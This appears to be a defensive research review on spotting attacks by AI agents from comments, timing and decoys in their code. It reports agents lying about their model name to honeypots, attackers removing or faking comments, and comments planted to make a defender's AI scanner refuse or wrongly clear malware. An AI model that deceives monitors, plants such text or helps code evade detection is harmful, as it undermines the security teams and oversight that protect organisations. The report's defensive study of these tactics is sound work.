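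The pace of commands doesn't separate hostile agents from harmless ones either. In Hernández and Lo Prete's recorded session, a legitimate coding agent ran five commands in ten seconds, which caused 64 program launches. At that rate, it would run 1,800 commands an hour, slightly more than Meyers's figure for attackers. It might not keep up that pace for an hour, but a rule that reacted to ten seconds of rapid activity would flag the agent anyway.

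Harmless agents also do things that look like attacks. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of records from customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of AI agents' hits on blocking rules, measured by the number of machines affected. One common cause was an add-on that lets coding agents control a web browser. To do this, it decrypted the browser's stored credentials, as password-stealing malware does.

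In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. Sophos' software blocked the download. Codex tried several variations over the next ten minutes, then switched to a second tool that attackers also misuse, which the software blocked too. Sophos says this kind of switching used to distinguish an active attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely. JADEPUFFER's repairs are therefore good evidence that an agent was running the attack, but similar repairs on an office computer would not be evidence of hostile activity.

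*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) gives the broadest figures on these false alarms. Fishbein's employer, the security company Intezer, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many organisations and classed about 73,000 of them (0.43%) as AI-related. The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Fishbein sorted these alerts into three groups.

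| Classification | Share of AI-related alerts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | A genuine Claude installer triggers a ransomware warning |
| Security risk without a known attack | 5.8% | A developer runs an agent with its permission prompts turned off |
| Real attack | 0.02% | A phishing email uses an AI company's name |

The last row amounts to about 15 alerts. Fishbein found no compromise caused by an organisation's own agent, and she mentions no outside agent breaking into a network. The genuine attacks she describes are phishing emails. Her figures show that harmless AI activity triggers a lot of alerts, but they can't show how well anyone could pick out a hostile agent among those alerts.

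Most of the alarms behind the 94.1% came from rules that companies had written before they used agents, and the AI-related group also includes employees connecting AI applications to their work accounts. The figure therefore isn't the error rate of a detector that reads comments. The growth figure is uncertain too. An increase of 685% is nearly eightfold, but Fishbein also says the alerts grew 18-fold in six months and doesn't explain the difference. Intezer sells automated alert sorting, so it benefits if customers believe they have too many alerts to handle themselves. But Sophos found the same kinds of false alarm in its own customers' records.

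### Why most alerts would be false

A made-up example shows how much harmless agents matter. Suppose a large company's computers run 1,000,000 commands and scripts a day. Coding agents that the company permits wrote 200,000 of them, an attacker's agent wrote 10, and people wrote the rest. A detector flags 90% of AI-written code and 1% of human-written code.

The detector would flag 180,000 of the permitted agents' executions, about 8,000 human ones and 9 of the 10 hostile ones. Suppose the company instead runs the detector only on a server where it permits no agents, and that server has 10,000 executions a day, including the same 10 hostile ones.

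| | Whole company | Server with no permitted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Executions a day | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| From permitted agents | 200,000 | 0 |
| From the hostile agent | 10 | 10 |
| Alerts | About 188,000 | About 109 |
| Hostile executions among the alerts | 9 | 9 |
| Alerts for each hostile execution | About 20,900 | About 12 |

The detector is equally accurate in both places. An analyst could check all 109 alerts from the server in a day, but no security team could check the 188,000 from the other place.

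A better detector would not help the company as a whole. Even a perfect one, which flagged all AI-written code and no human code, would raise 200,010 alerts, of which only 10 would be for hostile code. The detector only identifies AI-written code, and nearly all of that code in this company was written for harmless reasons.

Standard tests can hide this problem. On a test set with equal numbers of AI-written and human-written scripts, about 99% of the example detector's flags would be correct. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines how the rarity of attacks affects related detectors, which look for legitimate agents that an outsider has taken over.

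Ten hostile executions a day is also far more than most companies would see. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, which monitors many organisations, had tracked 26 cases of agent-driven attacks in 30 days. The VAPOR PANDA campaign in October suggests that the number has risen since, but on most days a typical company would still have no hostile agent, so every alert would be false.

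A real server could produce more alerts than the one in the example, for two reasons. First, Xu and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 9.9% of eight-line blocks of human code, whereas the example assumes 1%. If the server's payloads were that short and the detector had that error rate, it would produce about 1,000 alerts a day instead of 109. Second, a server with no agents may still run maintenance scripts written with a chatbot. If these made up 2,000 of its 10,000 daily executions, there would be about 1,900 alerts a day even at the 1% rate. However, scheduled scripts are usually the same every day, so an administrator could approve each one once and have the detector ignore it until it changed.

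The simple count also ignores the timing and source of the alerts, which would help the defender. An attacker's nine alerts would probably arrive close together and from the same program, while the hundred or so false ones would be spread across the day at about four an hour, so an analyst could look for clusters. This would work much less well across the whole company, because permitted agents also run many commands in quick succession.

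### Knowing which agents belong

The example suggests that a company should restrict text-based alerts to places where AI-written code is unexpected. To do that, it has to know which agents it runs and where.

In *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Canale and Soulis tested whether behaviour alone is enough to find agents. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", a program that does the same things but communicates with an ordinary online service instead of a language model. They built 12 simple agents, along with twins and other harmless programs, and ran everything five times on a Windows computer. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own tool, which also checks what service a program connects to and what software is installed, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of the runs.

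The tool is useful for listing a company's own agents but unsuited to catching an attack. It runs once an hour, so a 12-minute attack could begin and end between scans. It detected an intermittently active agent in only about one in three scans. It also looks for a connection between the scanned computer and a model, but a remote attacker's agent connects to the model from the attacker's machine. The tool was tested on one workstation with simple test programs, which provides little evidence about how it would perform on corporate networks.

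Fishbein recommends running permitted agents in containers or virtual machines, partly because this makes their activity easier to distinguish from the user's. If all the company's agents worked in known containers or virtual machines, a heavily commented script anywhere else would also be more suspicious. Hernández and Lo Prete similarly suggest that an organisation that doesn't expect coding agents on its servers can treat any it finds installed there as unauthorised.

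An outsider can hijack an agent on the permitted list through prompt injection, and its commands would then come from an approved program in an approved place, with the usual comments. A company therefore needs to apply rules against specific acts, like Hernández and Lo Prete's rules, to its permitted agents too.

### Session behaviour as an alternative

Defenders can also look at the timing of commands in a session, which doesn't require any text from the agent. *Fingerprinting AI Attacks* (Ballmer, 2026) describes three patterns: people pause irregularly while they type and think, scripts run fixed sequences at a regular pace, and agents execute commands quickly but pause to process the results. Ballmer offers no data to support this description and works for LimaCharlie, a company that sells security monitoring.

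A master's thesis completed at the Rochester Institute of Technology in April 2026 used a honeypot that imitates a computer with remote login and collected 281,621 sessions over two months. Some sessions were automated with Hydra, a program that guesses passwords. Others were conducted by hand, and a third group was AI-assisted, using ChatGPT and PentestGPT, a tool that applies language models to security testing. The author reduced each session to 24 measurements, including timing, login attempts and commands, and trained eight kinds of classifier to distinguish the three groups.

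The two best classifiers had an average F1 score of 0.809 across the groups, where 1 is perfect. The top three scored above 0.888 on AI-assisted sessions. Whenever any of the classifiers labelled a session as human, the label was correct.

That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because there were about 6,231 automated sessions for every human one, which implies a total of no more than about 45 human sessions. In a test that held out one session at a time, the best F1 score for human sessions was 0.732. With no other sessions mislabeled as human, that score means the classifier found only about 58% of the human sessions and mistook the rest for automated or AI-assisted attacks.

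The thesis is evidence that AI-assisted attacks can differ measurably from password guessing and manual attacks. It is weaker evidence about autonomous agents, since a person working from a chatbot's suggestions may behave quite differently from an agent running its own commands. Because all the automated attacks used Hydra, the classifiers may have learned to recognise that program more than automation in general. Each measurement summarises a whole session, so the results don't show how early in an attack a classifier could reach the same answer.

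The collection included no administrators or coding agents doing legitimate work. The classifiers could sort attackers by type, but nobody tested whether they could tell an attack from harmless activity. Nobody has tested this for detection from comments either.

Behaviour has practical advantages over text for live detection. A monitor can record the time of each command even if it can't read or decode the contents, and even if the agent writes no comments. But a pattern in behaviour only appears after several commands, while a single comment can be informative as soon as it arrives. Comments can also include a stated purpose, which a monitor can't get from timing.

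Trent suggests looking for a failed action followed within seconds by a corrected one, combined with an unusual density of comments. The two signals would probably work best together. They would flag much of JADEPUFFER's activity, but they would also have flagged Codex trying to install Python on a developer's computer if Codex had commented its commands.

### Using stated intent to sort alerts

Clark describes JADEPUFFER's self-narration as a "detection and triage opportunity" for defenders, but he doesn't propose a detection rule that requires reading comments. His recommendations after the attack are more conventional. He advises companies to monitor for malicious behaviour by database processes, restrict outgoing connections and watch for scheduled tasks that contact outside servers.

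The triage half of his claim is easier to defend. Suppose a rule against mass deletion has flagged two scripts, one with a comment about removing test data and the other with a comment about choosing databases for their "high ROI". An analyst with time for only one should start with the second. The analyst doesn't need the comment as proof, because the deletion has already justified an alert, and a mistake only delays the other case. This use also avoids much of the base-rate problem, since the analyst reads comments only in code that has already done something suspicious.

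The benefit depends on how often attackers' agents state a hostile purpose, which nobody has measured. Legitimate agents can also use alarming language. In one of Sophos' examples, Claude closed a user's browser and ran a Python script named `decrypt_wp_pass.py`, which accessed the browser's stored data. An attacker's agent could have chosen the same name. Sophos doesn't establish what the user had asked for, though it presents its examples as mostly harmless activity. Fishbein similarly found that alerts with titles such as "credential theft" came from legitimate development work or faulty detections.

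An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing the stated purpose with the agent's assigned task. Decrypting a password may make sense if a developer has asked for help recovering an old website, but a database server has no developer making such requests. If the company runs the agent, the agent's session log may contain the original request. If there is no request and no permitted agent on the machine, a script that decrypts passwords deserves urgent attention.

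A comment that openly describes theft or destruction is a reason to move an alert up the queue, but one that describes a deletion as routine maintenance shouldn't move it down, because the attacker controls the text and may have written it to mislead an AI analyst. This matters because software already closes many alerts without showing them to anyone. In Intezer's data, it closed 81.7% of AI-related alerts, and only 5.4% reached a human analyst.

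## What happens when attackers remove or fake the text?

The attacker controls every word in a payload, including the comments that a defender might treat as evidence. An attacker who expects someone to read the comments can leave them out or make them misleading.

Attackers lose very little by leaving out comments. A script runs just as well without them, and most of the models that Pan and colleagues tested showed no significant change when told not to write any. Defenders lose much more, since Xu and colleagues' detector caught less than half as many AI-written files when it couldn't score the comments.

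A script without comments also proves nothing about its author, since some models write few of them and some harnesses discourage them.

An example with invented figures separates the effect of removing the text from the effect of faking it. Suppose that 60% of agents' scripts and 5% of people's scripts contain self-narration, and that an investigator initially considers an agent and a person equally likely to have written a script. Among 100 scripts by agents and 100 by people, 65 would contain self-narration, and 60 of those would be by agents, so a script with self-narration has a 92% chance of being an agent's. The table shows what happens if operators then remove the text from half of the agents' scripts that had it, and if people also start faking it in their own scripts, raising their share from 5% to 20%.

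| Situation | Chance of an agent if the script has self-narration | Chance of an agent if it has none |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | 92% | 30% |
| Operators remove half of it | 86% | 42% |
| Operators remove half of it and people imitate it | 60% | 47% |

When attackers remove self-narration, fewer scripts contain it, but any that survives is still fairly strong evidence of AI use. Faking it is worse for investigators because it weakens the evidence even in scripts where the text is genuine. Nobody has published how often self-narration is left in, removed or faked in attack code, so an investigator can't calculate how strong the evidence is in an actual intrusion.

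### Agents that lie about their names

An agent can't so easily withhold text from the decoys in *Say Shibboleth*, because it has to supply a model name, and in some cases several pieces of prose, to get the login keys. But its operator can tell it to lie. Pasquini and colleagues tested this on their decoy change desk with six models, five in Hermes Agent and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, all with the aim of gaining access. They told each model to give a false name, using three names in turn, and ran the same attacks without that instruction for comparison.

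The agents gave the false name in 92% of the attacks and their own in the other 8%.

| How the system identified the model | Accuracy with no instruction to lie | Accuracy when told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing alone | 81% | 77% |
| Name first, then writing | 100% | 8% |
| Name first, then writing, with a correction | 100% | 79% |

The combined method failed because all three false names belonged to real models, so the system accepted them without analyzing the writing. The proposed fix is to accept a name only if the defender has stored writing from that model, and otherwise to identify the model from the writing.

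The correction worked well partly because the researchers deliberately tested it with false names for which they had no stored writing, so the corrected system was bound to reject them. The test doesn't show what would happen if an agent gave the name of another model whose writing was stored.

The correction also stops a defender from learning the names of models that nobody has studied. In the real attack by DeepSeek-V4.1, the corrected system would have ignored the name the agent gave and, if the agent had written any prose, chosen the most similar model it could identify. A defender could avoid this by recording both the name given and the model identified from the writing, and noting when they differ. A mismatch wouldn't prove that the operator had told the agent to lie, because agents in the main experiment often gave false names without being told to.

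The 77% accuracy from writing is surprisingly high, given that the same method was right in only 54% of attacks on this decoy in the main experiment. The six models are not unusually easy to recognise, since they averaged about 53% from writing in the main experiment. The single aim probably helped, as did stored examples covering every model, harness and aim in the test. The small drop from 81% to 77% is therefore more informative than either figure, although it comes from only six models on one decoy.

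Lying about a name is much easier than disguising a style. The agent only has to swap one name for another, whereas a model's style is spread across its choice of words, the order of its points and the details it includes, and the model may not know which of these habits are distinctive. Pasquini and colleagues told the agents to change only the name, so it is unsurprising that the agents' writing stayed much the same. The 77% applies to an attacker who changes only the name. Nobody has shown how well the method would work against one who also tried to change the writing.

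An agent can also avoid the decoy. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an attacking agent identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included specific clues, compared with 19% without them.

### Imitating an agent or another attacker

Adding chatty, tutorial-style comments to a script, by hand or with a chatbot, takes no special skill. The operator of an agent can also ask for comments in Chinese without knowing any Chinese, so the remark in the marimo intrusion is weak evidence of the attacker's nationality. Attackers used this kind of deception before they had language models. In *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues mention North Korean groups that added Russian-language text to their programs.

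Flores and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro also tested whether AI makes it easier to imitate a particular group. They gave Claude Opus 4 the company's published analysis of a spying toolkit and asked for code that behaved the same way. The code resembled the original as closely as the published description allowed, but making it a working tool would still require an expert. They conclude that such copies will mislead investigators who match only techniques and technical traces, and recommend also considering the attacker's aims, infrastructure and choice of victim. By the same reasoning, anyone who wants to imitate JADEPUFFER's comments can start from the examples Sysdig published.

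Comments can also misstate the purpose of the code. Darktrace's *AI/LLM-generated malware used to exploit React2Shell* describes a malicious Python script that opens with a comment calling it "Educational/Research Purpose Only". The attacker may have wanted to mislead readers, or the model may have added the line because the attacker had described the job as research to avoid a refusal. In the second case, the comment would be false but still good evidence that an AI wrote the script.

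### The forged clue in Olympic Destroyer

The best-documented forgery of this kind was in Olympic Destroyer, malware that attackers used against the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, in February 2018. It did not involve AI. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky examined the part that wiped files and found what looked like a link to Lazarus, a hacking group associated with North Korea.

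The link was a Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools insert into a program. It lists the tools that built the program and how many components each one produced. Kaspersky's researchers wrote on the company's Securelist site that the header exactly matched one in earlier Lazarus malware. Such a match would normally suggest that the same people had built both programs on the same system.

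The researchers then compared the header with the program. According to the header, the attackers had used Visual Studio 6, a version from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist then, and it began with startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. The researchers concluded that the attackers had copied the header from Lazarus malware. They also found another version of the wiper with a header that looked genuine. This version was apparently built less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, and the attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header.

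Kaspersky has given two accounts of its researchers' first reaction. On Securelist, they write that the match seemed "too good to be true" and felt from the beginning like a false flag, meaning evidence planted to make investigators blame someone else. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* instead reports that the match and other similarities first led them to a preliminary conclusion that Lazarus was responsible. They looked again because the motive and other details from the site of the attack didn't fit. If the second account is right, the forgery misled even specialists for a while.

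Investigators could expose the forgery because a Rich header describes how a program was built, and the rest of the program contains evidence of that. An imitated comment is harder to expose because a program runs the same way whether an AI or a person wrote its comments. The rest of the file may not contradict a fake, so investigators have to look for evidence outside it.

Exposing the forged header also didn't identify the real attackers. The Japan Times' *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat* (2018) quotes the Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk saying attribution was "getting impossible". That was too pessimistic, since his colleagues had just exposed a careful forgery, but they needed far more evidence than the header to do it.

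### Attackers who used Claude's name

Attackers have faked signs of AI involvement in at least one public case. JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026) describes malware that steals developers' passwords and keys, then uses them to add malicious code to the developers' projects on GitHub. The malware listed "claude" as the author of its changes, called commits, so that they would look like routine work by a coding assistant.

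The malware also copied the date of each project's last genuine commit, so one malicious commit appeared to be about 13 years old, long before Claude existed. GitHub's activity logs showed that the commits had been uploaded within the previous few days from a real developer's account. The malware had stolen that account's credentials, so the logs identified the account but not the person responsible. JFrog counted 57 back-dated commits across nine organisations.

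In a similar case, two companies disagree about how attackers made commits in Claude's name. The attackers added the commits to a project belonging to SAP, a German business software company, and then published malicious versions of four SAP packages in April 2026. According to Mend's *Shai-Hulud Strikes SAP* (2026), the malware made the commits through Claude Code's own access to GitHub, which it had found on an infected developer's machine. Upwind's *Mini Shai-Hulud Targets SAP npm Packages* calls the name on one of the same commits a "spoofed identity". Upwind's explanation is simpler. Mend notes that the commits had no digital signature, and IronWorm shows that malware can put Claude's name on a commit without using Claude. But the name doesn't show which explanation is right, and an investigator would need GitHub's access records to find out.

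A digital signature doesn't necessarily expose a commit made under a false name. In *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"*, Aguirre examines malware that spread through more than 400 software packages in August 2026. It made commits in Claude's name through a GitHub service that signs them automatically, so they appeared with a green "Verified" badge. Aguirre points out that the signature, though genuine, proves only that GitHub's system created the commit, not that any person intended the change.

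In all three cases, the attackers used an AI's name to make malicious changes look routine. None of them added planning notes or self-narration to make a manual intrusion look like an agent's work, and no public report appears to describe an attacker who did. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because investigators would probably overlook a good imitation.

Investigators also apply AI labels wrongly when attackers haven't tried to mislead them. For *Fake AI, real malware*, Sophos reviewed 86 of its cases from the year to June 2026 that had been tagged as involving AI. The tag was correct in only 34, and nearly all of those involved criminals using fake versions of AI products to spread malware.

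### Text aimed at the defender's own AI

Many defenders now use language models to examine suspicious code. These models process the comments as well as the code, so an attacker can write comments that don't affect how the program runs but interfere with the analysis.

In 2026 the security company ESET found a planted comment in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had used against a target in Ukraine. The script installs malware that only this group uses. The comment asked for help with a nuclear weapon, apparently to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. ESET calls the technique GuardBreaker. It doesn't report that the comment stopped any scanner.

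Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis of spyware that used a similar comment before UAC-0099 did. According to that analysis, the comment might disrupt a carelessly built system that gives a model the start of every file, but conventional detection methods still work. ESET also mentions a package whose main file repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times, probably to fill a model's context window.

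A decoy like GuardBreaker's is evidence of hostile intent, because an ordinary programmer has no reason to put a request for weapons advice in an installation script. A defender who finds one can treat the script as suspicious even if the scanner returns a refusal instead of a verdict. The decoy isn't evidence that an AI wrote the script, though, since a person could easily have added it.

#### False assurances in malicious scripts

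Attackers have also put notices in their code telling the defender's model that the code is safe. In March 2026 Cloudflare found scripts on its Workers service with thousands of lines of these notices, in several languages. To measure their effect, the company added such notices to 100 scripts that it knew to be malicious or abusive and had seven models judge the scripts. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports the results of 18,400 calls to the models.

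The notices often backfired. In an early test on short extracts, they led most of the cheaper models to treat the extracts as more suspicious. In the larger test, one leading model flagged 67% of the original scripts and 76% of those with the most notices. But another model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67% when the scripts contained only a modest number of notices.

Cloudflare also compared scripts by how much of the file the notices took up. The average detection rate was 53% when notices made up a tiny share of the file and 99% when they made up a large share, compared with 67% for the original scripts. The company takes this as evidence that a few notices help a script avoid detection, while a large number make it easier to detect. But notices make up a tiny share mainly in very long files, and the models missed most very long files, with or without notices, and caught nearly all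 short ones. Much of the difference could therefore come from file length, so the comparisons within a single model are more reliable.

The language of the notices also affected some models. Russian notices raised one model's detection rate by 14 percentage points. A defender's AI can therefore base part of its judgement on the language of a comment, which the attacker can choose.

Some leading models returned garbled text or refused to answer when scripts contained the largest number of notices. An automated system that blocks code only after a clear verdict of "malicious" would let those scripts through. ESET recommends that a missing answer trigger further checks and that no single model make the final decision on whether code is safe.

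#### Comments tailored to the detector

Carefully chosen comments can be far more effective. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) studied AI systems that check new code for security flaws before a project accepts it. They had a model write 125 working programs, each with a deliberate flaw that could make it crash, and add false comments claiming the code was safe. The model could see a detector's explanation of its verdict and revise the comments in response.

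Each of the four detectors had caught the flaw in at least 105 of the programs before the model added any comments. The tailored comments reversed 91% to 100% of those correct verdicts, although the code was unchanged. A plain, fixed comment making the same kind of claim reversed only 3% to 17%.

These detectors are weaker than the best a defender could now use. Two run on small specialised models and the other two on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are well behind current models. The attacker also had repeated access to each detector and its reasoning, which an intruder wouldn't normally have. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) reports a separate experiment that found much less effect. Thornton (2026) tested eight models, and comments claiming code was safe had no significant effect on detection overall, although they caused 28 individual misses.

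Telling detectors to distrust comments did not reliably protect them. The tailored comments still reversed more than 90% of verdicts for three of Wu and Nita-Rotaru's detectors, though the figure for the fourth fell from 96% to 42%. Some detectors described a comment as untrustworthy but still relied on its claim.

A more successful defence used another model to remove any comment it couldn't verify against the code before passing the code to the detector. Fewer than 3% of the false comments got past this filter. But the researchers tested it only on comments the attacker had written for unprotected detectors, so an attacker who adapted to the filter might do better.

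Cloudflare recommends removing all comments before a model analyses the code. Wu and Nita-Rotaru reject this because genuine comments help detectors find flaws. Comments may also help investigators work out who or what wrote the code. A defender can keep the original as evidence and give the AI tool a copy without comments when asking what the code does. Someone can then examine the comments separately and check whether they match the program's behaviour.

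### What a comment needs before it counts as evidence

To rely on a comment in the code, an investigator needs a supporting record that the attacker couldn't easily alter and that would look different if the comment were misleading. The right record depends on what the investigator is trying to establish.

| Question | What a comment might suggest | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI write the code? | Leaked planning or constant explanation | The same habits across many payloads, or model logs recovered from the attacker |
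| Is an agent choosing the steps live? | A remark about an earlier error | The defender's own record of that error, seconds before the new script arrived |
| Is the activity hostile? | A stated plan to steal or destroy data | The act itself, with no authorised task to explain it |
| Which model is involved? | A model's name or a familiar style | The provider's records or the attacker's session logs |
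| Did a stated event happen? | A claim that the attacker copied the data | Network or file records of the transfer |

Evidence for one conclusion doesn't necessarily support another. GitHub's logs showed that IronWorm's dates were false, but they couldn't show who was using the stolen account.

An attacker who plants one false comment can plant several, so two comments that agree are not independent evidence. Consistent habits across hundreds of payloads do make casual imitation less likely, because someone would have had to keep up the imitation in all of them.

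The timing of a live response is harder to fake than text, because a person would struggle to match JADEPUFFER's run of quick, specific repairs. If the defender's own logs record both the errors and the responses, they are evidence that an agent was at work, even if someone had told the agent to imitate another author.

An unsupported comment can still give investigators a lead. JADEPUFFER's backup claim, for example, gave them a server address to look for in the traffic.

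## How long will the signal stay useful?

The people who recommend reading agents' comments haven't said how long they expect it to work. Clark calls self-narration an opportunity that defenders "did not previously have". Trent gives a reason for the signal to last: comments are "expensive" for an attacker to strip out while keeping the agent effective. He adds that searching for comments doesn't replace behaviour-based detection.

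In his May report on the marimo intrusion, Clark was more pessimistic about signatures, the patterns that defenders record from known attacks. A fixed script repeats the same commands, including any typing mistakes, at every target, but an agent writes new commands for each one. He expects detection based on an attacker's goals, such as reading credentials or copying a database, to outlast detection based on particular commands.

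This doesn't contradict his later enthusiasm for self-narration, because an agent can keep the habit of commenting even when the wording changes. An agent that writes new code for each target may write new comments too, so a search for JADEPUFFER's exact words would soon stop working. A search for heavy commenting might still work.

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expect agents' signatures to be harder to establish and shorter-lived than those of conventional attacks. Defenders learn a pattern by seeing it repeatedly, so an attacker whose behaviour varies enough may never produce one. The models, harnesses and tools behind the patterns also keep changing. The report acknowledges that there is little data yet on what attacking agents look like to defenders.

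Pasquini and colleagues describe deception as a "depreciating asset" that loses value as it becomes public. They mean decoys, but the same reasoning applies to any habit that attackers can drop once they read about it. They have published the code for their own decoys and plan to have AI agents design new ones for each generation of models and harnesses. They haven't measured how quickly a published decoy stops working. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found that clues raised agents' recognition of honeypots from 19% to 97%, even though agents without the clues had seen nearly the same evidence.

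### What it costs to remove comments

Trent gives no evidence that removing comments has a serious drawback. The closest test is an experiment in which Pan and colleagues told models not to write comments. The table lists the four models that did significantly worse under that instruction, and includes Grok-4.1-Fast as an example of the rest.

| Model | Problems solved normally | Problems solved without comments |
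|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 53.7% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 59.6% | 46.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 72.5% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 58.2% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 85.1% | 84.8% |

The three largest losses were in models that normally open a solution with a block of comments, so Trent's claim is most accurate for the models that write the most text for defenders to read. But some of those models need very little text. GPT-5.4-Nano solved 57.0% of the problems when it was allowed one short comment per block of code, which was not significantly worse than normal.

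A model loses the benefit of writing comments only if it has to write code without them. Removing the comments after the code is finished avoids this loss, so whether they survive depends mainly on whether attackers care enough to remove them.

### Text changes more easily than behaviour

In *Detecting Vibe-Coded Malware* (2026), Roedig, Murphy and colleagues at University College Cork compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They had the AI coding tool Cursor write a shell script that finds a folder, compresses it and sends it to a web server. For safety, they used an invented folder and a server on the same machine.

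Cursor also wrote rules to detect the script with YARA, a common tool that searches files for patterns. It then wrote six more versions of the script, one at a time. Each had to do the same job without matching the existing rules, and Cursor updated the rules after each one to catch it. The new versions disguised the folder's name in various ways and sent the file with different programs. All six evaded the rules in place when they were written.

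The researchers then ran the scripts and recorded their system calls. Every version read the folder, made an archive and connected to the server. Falco, an open-source runtime detection tool, gave the same two warnings each time, one for reading the folder and one for the connection.

The comparison favoured behavioural detection. The researchers asked Cursor to evade the YARA rules but not Falco. They wrote the Falco rules for the exact folder and network port in the experiment, which a real defender wouldn't know in advance, and they didn't test how often harmless programs would trigger the same warnings. Falco also evaluates each event separately, so the researchers had to connect the reading and the sending themselves. They acknowledge that malware could make this harder by reordering its steps, spreading them across several processes or waiting between them.

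Still, stealing a folder remotely requires reading it and sending the contents somewhere, but doesn't require any particular wording in comments or reasoning text. The study is good evidence that behaviour is harder to change than text, but it can't show how much longer behavioural detection would last against an attacker trying to defeat it.

The scripts also help explain why comments survive. The researchers' published YARA rule looks for the folder's name and for upload commands. The first script's opening comment named the folder and said the script would compress and transfer it. In the seventh version, the opening comment said only "Data transfer script", probably because the folder's name would have matched a rule. But other comments still described the main steps, including making the archive and sending it. Cursor didn't need to remove these comments because they didn't affect whether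 the rules caught the script.

Roedig and colleagues deliberately kept the comments, partly to make the scripts less useful to criminals. They expect real attackers to remove such text. They report that Cursor would disguise the comments and names when asked, while ChatGPT refused.

### Have attackers begun to adapt?

No public report from 2026 appears to describe an attacker who removed an agent's comments because defenders had started reading them. This is only weak evidence that no attacker has done so, since without the comments an investigator might never suspect an agent.

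JADEPUFFER's return in July with ENCFORGE and sparser comments is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. Clark doesn't suggest the operator was hiding the text. The attacker did try to avoid another kind of detection by sending the first script one line at a time, so that no single request looked dangerous. But the final script had some comments, so avoiding them doesn't seem to have been a priority, whether a person or the agent made those choices.

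Other criminals are already using AI to test their tools against defences. Daily Security Review's *Sophos* describes a ransomware toolkit, found on a customer's systems, whose makers used several AI agents to test more than 70 ways of evading endpoint detection and response software. If products that flag comments became common, attackers could test against those too. The signal may have lasted partly because few defences react to it. If so, using it widely would make it stop being useful sooner.

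### New models and harnesses

The amount of text that agents leave could also change without anyone trying to hide it. To find out whether it is falling, researchers would need to give successive versions of the same model the same tasks and count the comments. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Pan and colleagues compared models' commenting with their test scores, not with their release dates.

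The little evidence available is mixed. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) includes a simple C program in which GPT-4o commented slightly more than the later GPT-4.1 did. In Pan and colleagues' data, explanations of why the code does something, the comments most like self-narration, rose from 23.9% of comment lines in Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 35.3% in Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Because these figures are shares of each model's comments, they don't show whether the newer model wrote more such explanations. The newer model also classified the comments, including its own.

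Harness developers can also increase or reduce the amount of text that agents leave in their code. An update like Anthropic's relaxing of Claude Code's no-comments rule could change many attackers' code at once without any of them noticing.

Many models now plan in separate reasoning text. This might make leaked planning notes rarer, though nobody seems to have measured it. Separate reasoning doesn't necessarily reduce ordinary comments, since OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reason before they answer but are near opposite extremes in how much they comment.

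Defenders are more certain to lose the signal in compiled tools, which contain no comments. But an agent still has to deliver and run the tool, as JADEPUFFER's agent did with ENCFORGE, and it may write commented scripts to do so.

Some evidence would remain even if every comment were removed. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* reports that classifiers identifying which model wrote a C program lost a median of only 2.5 percentage points of accuracy when comments were removed. Xu and colleagues found a much larger loss for separating AI code from human code. An investigator usually has to establish that an AI was involved before trying to identify which model it was.

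### When ordinary code looks the same

Comments and long names are useful evidence only if they are less common in other code. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) compared GitHub projects with and without detectable signs of AI-assisted changes. Projects with these signs had longer function, parameter and variable names on average in all six programming languages studied. *code_transformed* (2025) found that single-letter variable names, which most models avoid, had become steadily less common in Python projects on GitHub.

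Neither result proves that people have changed how they write. Some of the code in these projects is presumably AI-written, which would raise the averages even if no programmer changed habits. Whatever the cause, if descriptive names and tutorial-style comments become normal in a company's own scripts, they will no longer make an intruder's script stand out, even if the intruder does nothing to hide them. The company's scripts would also add to the false alarms that permitted agents already cause.

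### Proposals for wider detection

Mittelsteadt and colleagues argue that no single method will be enough to detect attacking agents, and they propose several that don't rely on reading an attacker's code. One is to give agents cryptographically verifiable IDs, which they would present to the operator when connecting to critical infrastructure. Attackers wouldn't volunteer to carry IDs, but if legitimate agents did, an agent without one would be easier to notice, though a hijacked agent with a valid ID would still be a problem.

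They also recommend decoys designed for agents. A simple existing form is the canary token, a fake password or key that alerts its owner when someone uses it. Grafana Labs, a software company, detected a real attack when the intruder tested a stolen cloud key that was a canary token. Mittelsteadt and colleagues estimate that canary tokens cost about $50 to set up and $1,200 a year to run, compared with about $8,000 and $2,000 for a honeypot like Palisade's.

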